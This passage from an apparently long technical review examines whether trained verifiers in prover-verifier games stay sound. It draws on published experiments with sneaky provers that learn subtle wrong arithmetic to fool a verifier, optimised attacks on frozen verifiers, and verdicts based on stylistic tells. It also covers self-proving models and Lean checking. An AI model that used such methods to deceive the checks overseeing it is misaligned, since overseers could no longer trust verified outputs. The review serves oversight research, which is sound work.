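In practice, researchers train the players alternately and accept whatever solution results. Kirchner and colleagues train a verifier and then a prover against it in each round, and they concede that they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently. Although the verifier moves first, its training doesn't account for how the next prover will respond. It learns from earlier provers' solutions, and the next prover then searches for the errors the verifier still makes.

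### A game that gradient descent solves

Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent does find the right protocol in a very small game they call the binary erasure channel. The input is a single bit, which the verifier must guess from the prover's message alone. The prover's objective is always to make the verifier guess 1. The prover can send "0" only if the bit is 0 and "1" only if the bit is 1. In either case it can instead send a blank, of which there may be several equivalent kinds. In the right protocol, the prover sends "1" whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier guesses 1 only when it receives that message.

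Their Theorem 4 shows that when both players learn at once, gradient descent leads to the good protocol if the prover starts with some chance of sending each message open to it and the learning rates are "reasonable". Their Theorem 5 shows that when the prover leads, it learns through gradient descent to send only blanks.

The following table uses their formulas to show why. A penalty on extreme confidence, here with weight 0.05, keeps the verifier's confidence between about 5% and 95%. The last two columns assume that the verifier has fully adapted to the prover.

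| How often the prover reveals a 1 | How often it reveals a 0 | Verifier's confidence in 1 after a blank | Prover's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.13 |
| 90% | never | 13% | 1.15 |
| always | never | 5% | 1.57 |
| never | never | 50% | 0.69 |

In the first row, the verifier is 95% confident after a "1", 50% after a blank and 5% after a "0". A prover that treats these figures as fixed gains by revealing its 1s more often and hiding its 0s. But blanks then come mostly from 0s, so the verifier's confidence after a blank falls, which increases the gain from revealing a 1. The process ends in the third row, where the prover's loss is higher than at the start, even though each step would have lowered it if the verifier's confidence had stayed fixed. A prover that leads accounts for the verifier's reaction and moves toward the last row instead.

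Theorem 4 shows that training can escape the coordination problem, which the equilibrium theorems do not establish. But its proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, whereas the two-speed method for a leading verifier requires the verifier to learn slowly. Anil and colleagues claim only local convergence for the verifier-led versions of this game.

The game also leaves out deception, which is the harder part of the problem. Its rules don't let the prover send "1" when the bit is 0, so there are no false proofs. The verifier becomes sound just by learning how often each message goes with each bit. A verifier that reads arguments has to learn how to check them, and most of the false arguments it might face will never appear in training.

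Anil and colleagues ran a simulation with small networks and 16 possible messages, updating the verifier five times for each prover update. The verifier found the right rule after roughly 400 iterations. They then froze it and tested it in two ways, by training the prover for another 500 steps and by optimising messages directly. In both tests, the verifier still accepted every 1 and no 0. They had continued training until it passed this kind of test, so the result shows that training can reach a sound protocol here, but not how reliably it does so.

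For comparison, they trained a verifier with a prover that was trained to help it guess correctly. Under attack, this verifier accepted every 0 as well as every 1. (Their table calls this zero precision, which is impossible for a verifier that accepts every 1. The caption correctly calls it zero specificity, since the verifier rejected none of the 0s.) The verifier probably failed because a cooperative pair can adopt one of the blanks as a code for 1, and a dishonest prover can send the same blank for 0.

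### Soundness against the provers that training finds

A trained verifier has faced only the provers that training produced. Cryptographers also study protocols, called arguments, that are sound only against limited provers, but they can name the assumption that this soundness depends on.

In the three-colouring protocol, the prover can make each locked box by combining the vertex's colour with a random number and publishing a hash of the result, which is a short fingerprint computed by a fixed public function. A prover that could open one box to show either of two colours would pass every round, but opening a box both ways requires two different inputs with the same hash. For a good hash function with a 256-bit output, the best known general attack takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, or more than $10^{38}$.

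The soundness proof shows that anyone who can cheat efficiently can also find such a pair of inputs. Years of failed attempts to break the hash function are therefore evidence that the protocol is sound. The designer can also use a longer fingerprint, which adds little work for the honest parties but multiplies the cheater's work many times over.

Nobody has named a problem, believed to be hard, that a prover would have to solve to fool a given trained verifier. The definition that Kirchner and colleagues use is restricted to a single model family, but this doesn't replace the missing hardness assumption, because the same model can use more computation to search for a solution that fools the verifier. If one in 10,000 of its wrong solutions fools the verifier, a prover that writes 10,000 of them and submits the one with the highest score succeeds about 63% of the time.

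The best available substitute for a guarantee is to measure how much effort an attack takes. Kirchner and colleagues count the training steps a new sneaky prover needs to find a weakness, and this number generally rises over the rounds. They describe their attacks as far from complete and know of no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the family. They also leave out attacks that use the verifier's weights, although soundness in the original sense has to hold against a prover that has access to the verifier's whole program. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the theory's strength doesn't carry over to machine learning systems as it does to cryptography.

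The measured effort describes only the attacks that someone has tried, and a better attack can lower it overnight.

### Verifiers that the architecture can't express

The 2021 theorem assumes the verifier can choose a rule that is complete and sound. A network's design may rule this out before training begins. In Hammond and Adam-Day's graph experiments, for instance, the verifier's graph network has two layers and the prover's has five. The number of layers limits which graphs such a network can tell apart, so the researchers could calculate how well the verifier could do alone.

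For small, formal tasks, researchers can show that a sound verifier exists by setting its weights by hand. For other tasks, the obvious response is to enlarge the verifier, but this has a drawback. Kirchner and colleagues found that training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and that a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. They suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they don't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

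Interactive protocols also need unpredictable challenges, but a network may make some choices more often than others. A simple remedy is to take the random choices from an ordinary random number generator.

### Verdicts based on tells

A verifier can reach high accuracy without checking anything, like the one that only looked at whether an argument began with "clearly" or "obviously". Anil and colleagues call such a surface feature a "tell", as in poker. The writing styles of a helpful prover and a sneaky prover can become tells, because the helpful prover's solutions are mostly correct and the sneaky prover's are mostly wrong.

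Kirchner and colleagues looked for telltale differences between the provers' solutions by training a very small model to guess which prover had written each one. Its score was how often it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 in the last round. Under the alternative reward, which prioritizes fitting the role over being convincing, the provers remained easy to tell apart throughout. The researchers suspect that this is why that reward worked worse, since solutions that are easy to attribute teach the verifier little about correctness.

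The game discourages tells, because a sneaky prover gains by copying whatever style the verifier trusts. If a tell survives, freezing the verifier and continuing to train the prover exposes it. Both remedies are partial. A score of 0.5 rules out only the tells that a very small model can learn, and a larger verifier might rely on subtler ones.

Tells, features of the prover's messages that correlate with the answer without proving it, can even help early in training. Anil and colleagues sometimes train the prover on the decision problem beforehand, so that its first messages contain tells and the verifier doesn't learn to ignore the messages. The verifier then has to learn to check the proof instead of relying on the tells.

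### Repeated errors

Repetition makes an interactive proof more reliable because each run uses new random coin flips to change the verifier's question. Rerunning a network on the same text changes only the random choices in its output, so a misleading step in the argument can cause the same mistake again.

A verifier's average error of 10% isn't enough to predict whether voting will help. If the verifier has a 10% chance of error on every claim, independently in each run, a majority vote over 11 runs is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If it always fails on the same 10% of claims, the error rate stays at 10% however many runs are used.

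To distinguish the two cases, Hammond and Adam-Day ran their trained models ten times on each test problem and counted the problems on which the verifier was wrong every time. This count can miss many errors that voting won't fix. If a verifier is wrong 60% of the time on some problem, a majority vote over many runs will almost surely be wrong, but the verifier has only a 0.6% chance of being wrong in all ten runs.

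Using several verifiers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. A more promising remedy is to randomise what the verifier checks, for example by running code on fresh random inputs or examining a randomly chosen step. Repeating the check with new random choices then reduces the chance of missing a flaw, provided that a fair share of those choices expose the flaw and the verifier recognises it when they do.

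### Where the labels come from

The designers of the sumcheck verifier needed no examples, because they derived its rule from the definition of the problem. A trained verifier needs a set of claims with known answers, as Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge, and as Kirchner and colleagues do too. This limits the method on questions that nobody can yet answer reliably, which is where people would most like to use it.

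The guarantees also depend on the labels, since even a perfect equilibrium would guarantee only that the verifier agrees with them. Kirchner and colleagues label solutions by their final answer alone, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct. In Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiments, an inserted bug must make the program fail at least one test, so a bug that no test catches would not count.

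For some problems, one can generate claims whose answers are already known. Shuffling a graph's vertices gives an isomorphic pair, and multiplying two primes gives a composite number. But such claims may be easier than the ones that matter, or different from them. For other problems, Kirchner and colleagues suggest training on many labelled subjects in the hope that the verifier's skill carries over to unlabelled ones, or replacing labels with signals such as the consistency of a model's answers. They tested neither idea, and a model's answers can be consistent but wrong.

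## How sound have trained verifiers been in experiments?

Researchers test whether a trained verifier is sound by freezing it, then optimising a prover, or the messages themselves, to make it accept false claims. The evidence has to come from such attacks because training does not prove soundness.

### A frozen verifier in an image game

In 2021, Anil and colleagues ran such attacks on the binary erasure channel and on a visual game called FindThePlus. In FindThePlus, each input is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, three squares wide, and the verifier must decide whether the plus is blue. The prover sees the whole grid and sends a list of 32 numbers. The verifier converts these into four positions and decides using only a small window of the grid at each one. It therefore relies on the prover for where to look, but it can check for itself whether a blue plus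 is there.

The trained prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the position of the patch most likely to pass for one. The researchers then attacked the frozen verifier, both by training the prover further and by using a numerical optimiser to adjust the 32 numbers in the prover's message separately for each grid. For comparison, they also attacked a verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover.

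| | Verifier trained in the game | Verifier trained with a cooperative prover |
|---|---|---|
| Blue pluses accepted | 100% | 100% |
| Red pluses rejected, after further training of the prover | 100% | 0% |
| Red pluses rejected, after direct optimisation of messages | 99% | 0% |

(As with the erasure channel, the paper's table heads the figures for red pluses "precision", but they are specificity, the share of "no" inputs that the verifier rejects.)

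The contrast between the columns is the strongest result in the paper. Both verifiers did well with the provers they had trained with, but only the one trained against an adversary withstood the attacks. The 99% is still an average. On about one red plus in a hundred, the optimiser found a message that the verifier accepted, and the same message would work every time, so the soundness error is 1 by the standard of an interactive proof.

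The 99% is also the best figure the researchers obtained. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, so they reported its score from the point when it did best against optimised messages, in the best of four runs. The paper gives no figures for the other runs. The verifier had reached a perfect score against the further-trained prover long before that point. Someone who had stopped training there and tested the verifier only against that prover could have recorded perfect soundness, even though directly optimised messages could still fool it.

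### Sneaky solutions to school mathematics

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the game, previously tested on coloured grids, to written solutions of grade-school word problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. They added 100,000 machine-written problems to an existing collection and trained the prover and the verifier on separate halves of the total.

Each round began by training the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The verifier learned to score a correct solution above an incorrect one for the same problem. The prover, instructed to be either helpful or sneaky, was then trained by reinforcement learning to write solutions that this verifier scored highly. In the main run, the round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones.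 Both models were then reset to their initial weights. Only the verifier's training data changed between rounds, since it now included the latest prover's solutions.

The errors in sneaky solutions became subtler. One early solution converts three hours into 150 minutes and adds 45 and 90 to get 110. A later one splits the cost of painting 1,150 square feet between two people, when a gallon covers 400. Its only mistake is giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three and calculates each person's share as $100 instead of $75.

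The sneaky prover generally needed more training steps to succeed in later rounds. But it shared weights with the helpful prover, which might have slowed it down, so Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only for the sneaky role. They trained these provers for up to 8,000 steps against frozen verifiers from five rounds, using three different rewards: the main training reward, an alternative that prioritizes fitting the role, and the verifier's score alone.

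The verifier's resistance to attack depended heavily on its size relative to the prover. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute (the computation spent on its initial training), no attack succeeded after round 0. When it had a thousandth, attackers using the main reward or the score alone kept finding exploits until round 4. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's solutions became incoherent. Asked for the age of a girl's father, one prover wrote a long passage about introducing useful notation and answered 385 dollars, when the correct answer was 45.

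The finding that no attack succeeded is weaker than it seems. With either of the role-based rewards, an attack counted as a success only if at least 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct solutions. Suppose correct solutions score 1 on average, and an attacker's wrong solutions score 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The wrong solutions average 0.33, so the attack counts as a failure even though the verifier fully accepts a third of them. These tests show how hard it is to fool the verifier routinely, whereas soundness requires that, on every problem, the verifier is almost never fooled.

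Another test gave the verifier a pool of solutions to one problem, half of them wrong, and checked whether the one it scored highest was correct. A larger pool is harder because it contains more wrong solutions that the verifier might score highly. Verifiers from later rounds picked a correct solution more often. The helpful prover wrote the solutions, though, so the wrong ones had not been optimised to deceive the verifier.

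### The reward that fits the theorem did worse

The reward used in the main training produced a sounder verifier than the alternative reward did, even though the alternative meets the conditions of Kirchner and colleagues' equilibrium theorem and the main reward breaks one of them.

With the main reward, the sneaky prover needed more steps to succeed as the rounds went on, as one would hope. With the alternative, the number of steps fell from round 1 to round 3 and did not start rising until round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers soon settled into distinct styles, and that the verifier therefore learned to recognise the style rather than the mistakes.

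The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data for the main reward, then reused it for the alternative. They allow that the alternative may need more rounds, and they never showed its solutions to people. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a reward based on its equilibria. The theorem describes the outcome for a perfect prover and verifier, but a reward with worse equilibria in theory can give a real verifier more useful opponents during training.

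### People with 45 seconds

The verifier in these experiments stands in for a person, so Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people could check the solutions. They gave 75 paid raters 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgments. They dropped four raters who did no better than chance and left out the problems that a prover always or never solved in 128 attempts, which were about a third of the total in each round.

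Raters did well on solutions from the initial model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. They became slower and less accurate on solutions from a model trained only for correct answers. That model began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible, although its answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, raters made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily optimised solutions. Raters improved from round to round on the helpful prover's solutions and ended about as accurate as they were on the initial model's.

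This study is good evidence that training against a small verifier can make text easier for a hurried reader to check, but not that people can resist a deceptive prover, because the wrong solutions in the study were the models' ordinary mistakes.

The evidence on deception comes from an earlier pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten raters had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions was fairly high but declined from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data. Fatigue would produce the same decline even if the solutions hadn't become more deceptive, while learning would have partly hidden a real increase in deception. The paper's abstract reports the decline without this warning.

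### The price in accuracy

The helpful prover learned to write legible solutions. It solved more problems than the initial model but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone.

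Kirchner and colleagues suspect that their design exaggerates the legibility tax. The prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text, so pressure to write simply could interfere with its reasoning. They suggest using one model to solve the problem and another to turn its solution into a readable proof.

Kim and Lee (2026) divide the work in this way in a game where a faithful and a sneaky translator rewrite a fixed solver's solutions. The solver was the small language model Llama-2-7b-chat, trained only for correct answers, and the verifier had about a fifth as many parameters. Training ran for eight rounds on 16,000 school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

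| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax has almost disappeared, but much of this is because the faithful translator receives the solver's final answer in its instructions and only has to copy it, which it did 99.8% of the time. The ordinary game is also a weak baseline, because its prover had to write a finished proof without first working through the problem. Kim and Lee concede that this may have caused much of its loss.

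Whether the translated solutions are checkable matters more, but the evidence on this is limited. Kim and Lee report that the sneaky translator took more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first. Both translators started afresh in each round and trained against a frozen verifier, so the extra steps suggest that the verifier had become more robust. But Kim and Lee did not separately attack the finished verifier with a translator trained only to deceive, and they did not test the solutions on people.

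Kim and Lee's sample output gives some reason for doubt. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. By the last round, the faithful translator calculates today's figure as 126 and then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps but answers 126. Kim and Lee observe that the faithful translations become shorter and more structured, but this one omits the step that would have shown which answer was right, so the reader has to do the addition to tell which translation is faithful.

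### Verifiers that ask questions

The verifiers in all these experiments read a single message. Hammond and Adam-Day compared this single-message game with protocols in which the verifier can ask questions, including debate and the game they proposed to replace it, played with one or two provers.

Hammond and Adam-Day's first task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten vertices are isomorphic. In the one-prover version of the replacement game, the verifier became almost perfectly accurate. The one-message game, debate and the two-prover version brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the difference mainly to the task, which is easy for a verifier that can question one prover. The verifier picks a random vertex in one graph and asks for the matching vertex in the other. It can't ask in the one-message game, and the method is harder to learn with two provers.

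The researchers also varied the verifier's size and compared the trained prover with one that sent random messages. The trained prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone but large enough to learn the questioning method. Interactive proofs are meant for this situation, and it is encouraging that training can find such a method. But asking about one vertex is not a sound test by itself, because a cheating prover can often answer correctly if the two graphs differ in only a few places. The researchers did not optimise a new prover against the finished verifier to see how often this happens.

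The second task was closer to real use. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program did what its description asked, with GPT-4o as the prover. For each programming problem, the dataset paired a correct program with one that contained a subtle bug. Over eight rounds, the researchers sampled conversations, fine-tuned the models on the successful ones and started again with the larger collection. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The two versions of the replacement game did best, raising accuracy by about 11%.

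This gain depends partly on how the lone verifier was trained. Its fine-tuning data included only cases it had judged correctly. A verifier that starts out rejecting most programs is therefore trained mostly on correct rejections, and learns to reject even more. Both the lone verifier and the debate judge did this. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced some of the verdicts in the data with the true answer, replacing a smaller share as training went on. The lone verifier's accuracy rose a great deal, while the protocols' accuracy changed little, rising for some and falling for others. The advantage of having a prover must therefore have narrowed.

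For most protocols, the number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts was also lower than for the lone verifier, and it was lowest for the two-prover game. With the corrected training data, this number fell for every protocol, and debate did particularly well. A ranking of protocols can therefore change with a detail of the training method that is unrelated to the theory.

None of these figures isolates false acceptances under attack. The count of repeated failures combines faulty programs that the verifier accepted with working ones that it rejected. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute their protocols' success to a low false negative rate and a high true positive rate, but each rate determines the other, and both concern only working programs. The prover was also trained alongside the verifier, so a new prover trained to exploit the finished verifier might have caused many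 more false acceptances.

### Verdicts from models nobody trained for the game

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) instructed existing language models to act as prover and verifier, without training them further. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds most doubtful. The exchange can last up to twelve turns. If the verifier accepts and the prover never changed its answer, the system reports the answer with high confidence. Otherwise, it can pass the question to a stronger model or a person.

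On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the main pair of models accepted 77% of the answers in this way, and 84.2% of those were right. The share of right answers was about 30 percentage points lower among the rest. A second pair accepted fewer answers, but a larger share of those were right. From these figures we can estimate how often each verifier accepted right and wrong answers.

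| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked by Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4, checked by GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 77% | 43% |
| Accepted answers that were right | 84.2% | 97.6% |
| Other answers that were right | about 54% | 62.8% |
| Right answers that the verifier accepted | about 84% | about 54% |
| Wrong answers that the verifier accepted | about 53% | about 5% |

The last row is very different from the second. With the first pair, five in six of the answers a user sees are right, which may be good enough for many purposes, but the verifier accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Precision was high largely because the prover was usually right to begin with. The second verifier was far stricter about wrong answers, but it also rejected nearly half of the right ones.

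On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader set of expert-level questions, answers that weaker pairs accepted were no longer more likely to be right than those they rejected, and were sometimes less likely. Sedoc and colleagues explain that the verifier didn't know enough about the subjects to judge the claims. Such verdicts don't meet even the weakest requirement for a proof system, that the verifier accept true claims more often than false ones.

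The provers in this study defended answers they had chosen themselves and received no reward for convincing the verifier of a wrong one. The false acceptances in the table therefore come from ordinary mistakes, and a prover optimised to deceive could probably cause more. Sedoc and colleagues claim no formal soundness for their method and present it only as a way to decide which answers to report.

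### When a failed attack is evidence of soundness

One message that convinces a verifier of a false claim proves it unsound, but a test can prove it sound only by ruling out every such message that any prover could send, which is feasible only in the smallest games. In the binary erasure channel game, for example, the verifier's only input is one of 16 symbols, so 16 trials show how it responds to every possible message.

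In FindThePlus, the prover's 32 numbers affect the verdict only through the positions of four windows, and the verifier's final step is linear, adding up what each window contributes. For each grid, one could therefore try a fine mesh of positions for each window separately and combine the most convincing ones. This would be a much stronger test than the optimiser Anil and colleagues used, which improves a message by small adjustments and can get stuck.

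Researchers can't test a verifier on every possible written solution, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{800}$ texts of 200 words. They can only sample attacks, and a verifier's resistance to one attack may not carry over to another. Kirchner and colleagues saw this in a version of their game without roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. Over the rounds, most verifiers withstood that kind of prover for longer, but their resistance to new sneaky provers trained with the two role-based rewards improved only in some cases. They also point to image recognition, where a decade of work on defences against adversarial inputs has had limited success.

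A failed attack on a language model's verifier therefore supports only a narrow claim, such as "provers of this size, trained for 8,000 steps with these three rewards, did not learn to fool it routinely on school mathematics". This still helps in comparing two verifiers that have faced the same attacks, or in estimating how much training a deceptive prover would need. But 8,000 steps is about as long as Kirchner and colleagues trained their correctness-only model, and the test does not cover a prover trained against the same verifier for ten times as long.

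## Can a guarantee be kept by fixing the verifier or measuring its errors?

A failed attack proves little about a trained verifier, because nobody can state the rule it follows. The direct remedy is to write the verifier's rule by hand, prove it sound, and train only the prover. For tasks where nobody can write such a rule, researchers have tried to derive weaker guarantees from errors they can measure.

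### Training only the prover

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model self-proving if it answers a question and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. Let $\mu$ be a distribution of questions, each with one correct answer. The verifier $V$ always accepts correct answers from some honest prover, and its soundness error is $s$. The model $P$ reads a question $x$, gives an answer $y$, and then replies to $V$'s queries. Its verifiability is

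$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim P(x)}\left[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P\right].$$

A model is $\beta$-self-proving if this probability is at least $\beta$.

Soundness depends only on $V$, so it holds for every question whatever the model learns, even if training makes the model deceptive. Verifiability depends on the model and is only an average over $\mu$, so it may be much lower on questions from another source. The completeness of $V$ doesn't prevent this because, as Amit and colleagues point out, the classical theory gives no guarantee for a prover that is almost honest.

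Since $V$ accepts wrong answers with probability at most $s$, a $\beta$-self-proving model answers correctly with probability at least $\beta - s$. With $\beta = 0.96$ and $s = 0.01$, this is at least 95%. If $V$ rejects an answer, the user can ask the model again, but each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted. With $s = 0.01$, a model that is always wrong could have an almost 10% chance of getting an answer accepted within ten attempts. The verifier should therefore have a much smaller soundness error if users will retry.

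### Learning to prove

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. Transcript learning uses records of conversations that $V$ accepted. The model learns to reproduce the prover's side of each record, including the answer. If $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the successive pieces of text in the prover's messages, each update moves the weights in the direction

$$(a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n)\,\big(\nabla \log a_1 + \cdots + \nabla \log a_n\big),$$

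which is the gradient of the probability of reproducing the whole record. $V$ accepts every record, so the average of this probability is a lower limit on verifiability, and training pushes the limit up. Amit and colleagues prove that the method converges if this average is a concave function of the weights, which it generally isn't for neural networks. In their bound, the number of records needed grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages, so short proofs are easier to learn.

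The records can come from running the honest prover, if it is fast enough, as in a doubly-efficient proof. Otherwise, one can sometimes choose the proof first and build the question around it. For example, factoring $p - 1$ for a given large prime $p$ is generally hard, but one can pick some factors, multiply them, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime. However, a model trained on primes constructed this way may learn patterns specific to the construction and do badly on other primes.

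Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback needs no records. The model answers a question and argues for its answer, the training program simulates $V$, and the weights change only if $V$ accepts. On average, these updates follow the gradient of verifiability. A model that never convinces $V$ is never updated, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with transcript learning.

They tested both methods on greatest common divisors. Suppose the model claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. Its proof is a pair of integers, here 1 and −1, and $V$ checks that $1 \times 212 - 1 \times 159 = 53$ and that 53 divides both inputs. The claimed number can't be too large, because it is a common divisor. It can't be too small either, because the true greatest common divisor divides any such combination of the two inputs. No wrong answer can pass, so the soundness error is zero.

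The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million weights, and the inputs were numbers up to 10,000. The table shows its results on pairs it had not seen in training.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers that the verifier accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no proofs |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

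In the second row, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, although only 1.2% were wrong. About 97% of the rejected answers were therefore correct, but the model could not prove them. Adding worked steps helped most. The model writes out the first steps of the calculation before the proof, and a simple program removes those steps before the verifier reads the proof.

The gain from reinforcement learning is hard to determine because the paper puts the starting point at 60.3% in its table, 48% in a graph and 40% in the text. The reinforcement learning run took more than a month on one graphics processor, while each run with worked steps took about 75 minutes.

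The experiment shows that a network can learn to prove its answers, but the task doesn't need a powerful prover. Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly, so the verifier could have computed the answers itself with a little more work. Each new kind of question also needs its own verifier and, with present methods, its own model.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Amit and colleagues count models that write proofs in Lean as self-proving models for one particular proof system. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and proofs exactly, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The checker doesn't interact with the prover or use randomness, so a Lean proof is a traditional written proof. If the checker accepts it, the theorem is true no matter who or what wrote the proof, unless the checker has a bug or the proof relies on a false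 assumption.

This matters more as models write more mathematics than people can referee. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of a large collection of results from an internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the collection contains 722 manuscripts from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Two days later, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that 162 had been verified in Lean. OpenAI warns that some of the others could contain errors. The lack of a Lean proof isn't evidence that a result is false, but readers of those 560 manuscripts have to judge the arguments some other way.

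Even for the 162, the checker confirms only the formal statement, which may differ from the claim in the manuscript. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The claim that, for any natural numbers $a$ and $b$, $a - b$ is never negative is false in ordinary arithmetic, but a careless translation of it into Lean is easy to prove. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) gives this kind of subtraction as an example of such a mismatch. *FaithSieve* (2026) treats three other faults as critical: proving the converse, assuming what was to be proved, and changing the conclusion.

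No program can determine whether a translation is faithful by comparing it with an answer key. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collects 227 statements from university textbooks and notes that one statement may have several faithful versions in Lean. It therefore treats faithfulness as a separate requirement from being valid Lean code. Somebody has to compare the original statement with its Lean translation, and researchers increasingly ask language models to do it. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) tests models by asking them to label each pair "aligned" or "misaligned". A model in this role is again a learned verifier, with all the weaknesses of one. The remaining task is much smaller, though, because the reader only has to understand the statement and its definitions, not the proof.

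A checked proof also doesn't have to be legible. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Software has the same gap between the formal statement and the intended one. Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus check code against a formal specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) adds an audit of the submitted work, which can overrule the program verifier.

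That paper also describes training against automatic checks as the dominant method for the later stages of language model training. But a set of tests is not a sound verifier, and an answer key covers only questions that people can already answer.

### Bounding what a verdict rests on

Nobody can write an exact rule for recognising a boat in a photograph. For such classification tasks, *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) trains the verifier and then uses its measured errors to bound how informative its evidence is. The verifier, Arthur, sees only a small part of each input, called a feature, such as a few patches of an image. The helpful prover, Merlin, picks features that lead Arthur to the right class, and the hostile prover, Morgana, picks features that lead him to the wrong one. Arthur can't tell which prover chose a feature,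 and he may decline to answer.

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. Suppose every photo shows sea, sky, and either a boat or an island. Merlin could show Arthur the sea when there is a boat and the sky when there is an island. Arthur would classify every photo correctly, although neither feature has anything to do with the class. Morgana breaks the code by showing him the sky in a photo of a boat.

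The precision of a feature is the share of inputs containing it that belong to the same class as the input Merlin took it from. If boats and islands are equally common, the sea has a precision of 50%, while a mast might have 99%. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails to give the right class with Merlin's help, and $\epsilon_s$ the share on which Morgana gets him to give the wrong class, each measured on whichever class has the higher figure. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the average precision of Merlin's features is at least

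$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + (\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s / B}.$$

$B$ is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. $\alpha$ compares the provers' strength by dividing Morgana's success rate by Merlin's on inputs that contain features Merlin uses to convince Arthur. $\kappa$ measures a quirk of the dataset that lets uninformative features go undetected.

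An extended version of the paper's example shows how $\kappa$ matters. The first class has 99 pictures, each of a different fish, and one picture of 99 different fruits. The second class has 99 pictures, each of a different one of those fruits, and one picture of all 99 fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Arthur is wrong only on the two pictures with 99 objects, so both errors are 1%. But each fish and each fruit appears in exactly one picture of each class, so every feature has a precision of 50%. Here $\kappa$ is 99, and the bound correctly falls to 49%.

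With classes of equal size, a completeness error of 5% and a soundness error of 1%, the bound is 94% if $\kappa/\alpha$ is 1, 85% if it is 10, and a worthless 44% if it is 100. The guarantee therefore depends on $\kappa$ and $\alpha$, which are both hard to know. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that both stay within modest limits, but acknowledge that nobody can currently confirm this about $\kappa$ for a real dataset. They conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find the troublesome features even where they exist. For $\alpha$, they argue that Morgana should do about as well as Merlin if her search method is at least as powerful as his.

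This requirement is weaker than that of the equilibrium theorems, because Morgana only has to match Merlin on the features he uses, not find every possible deception. But the guarantee is also narrower. It covers the average quality of the features that this Merlin selects, not Arthur's verdict on any particular input.

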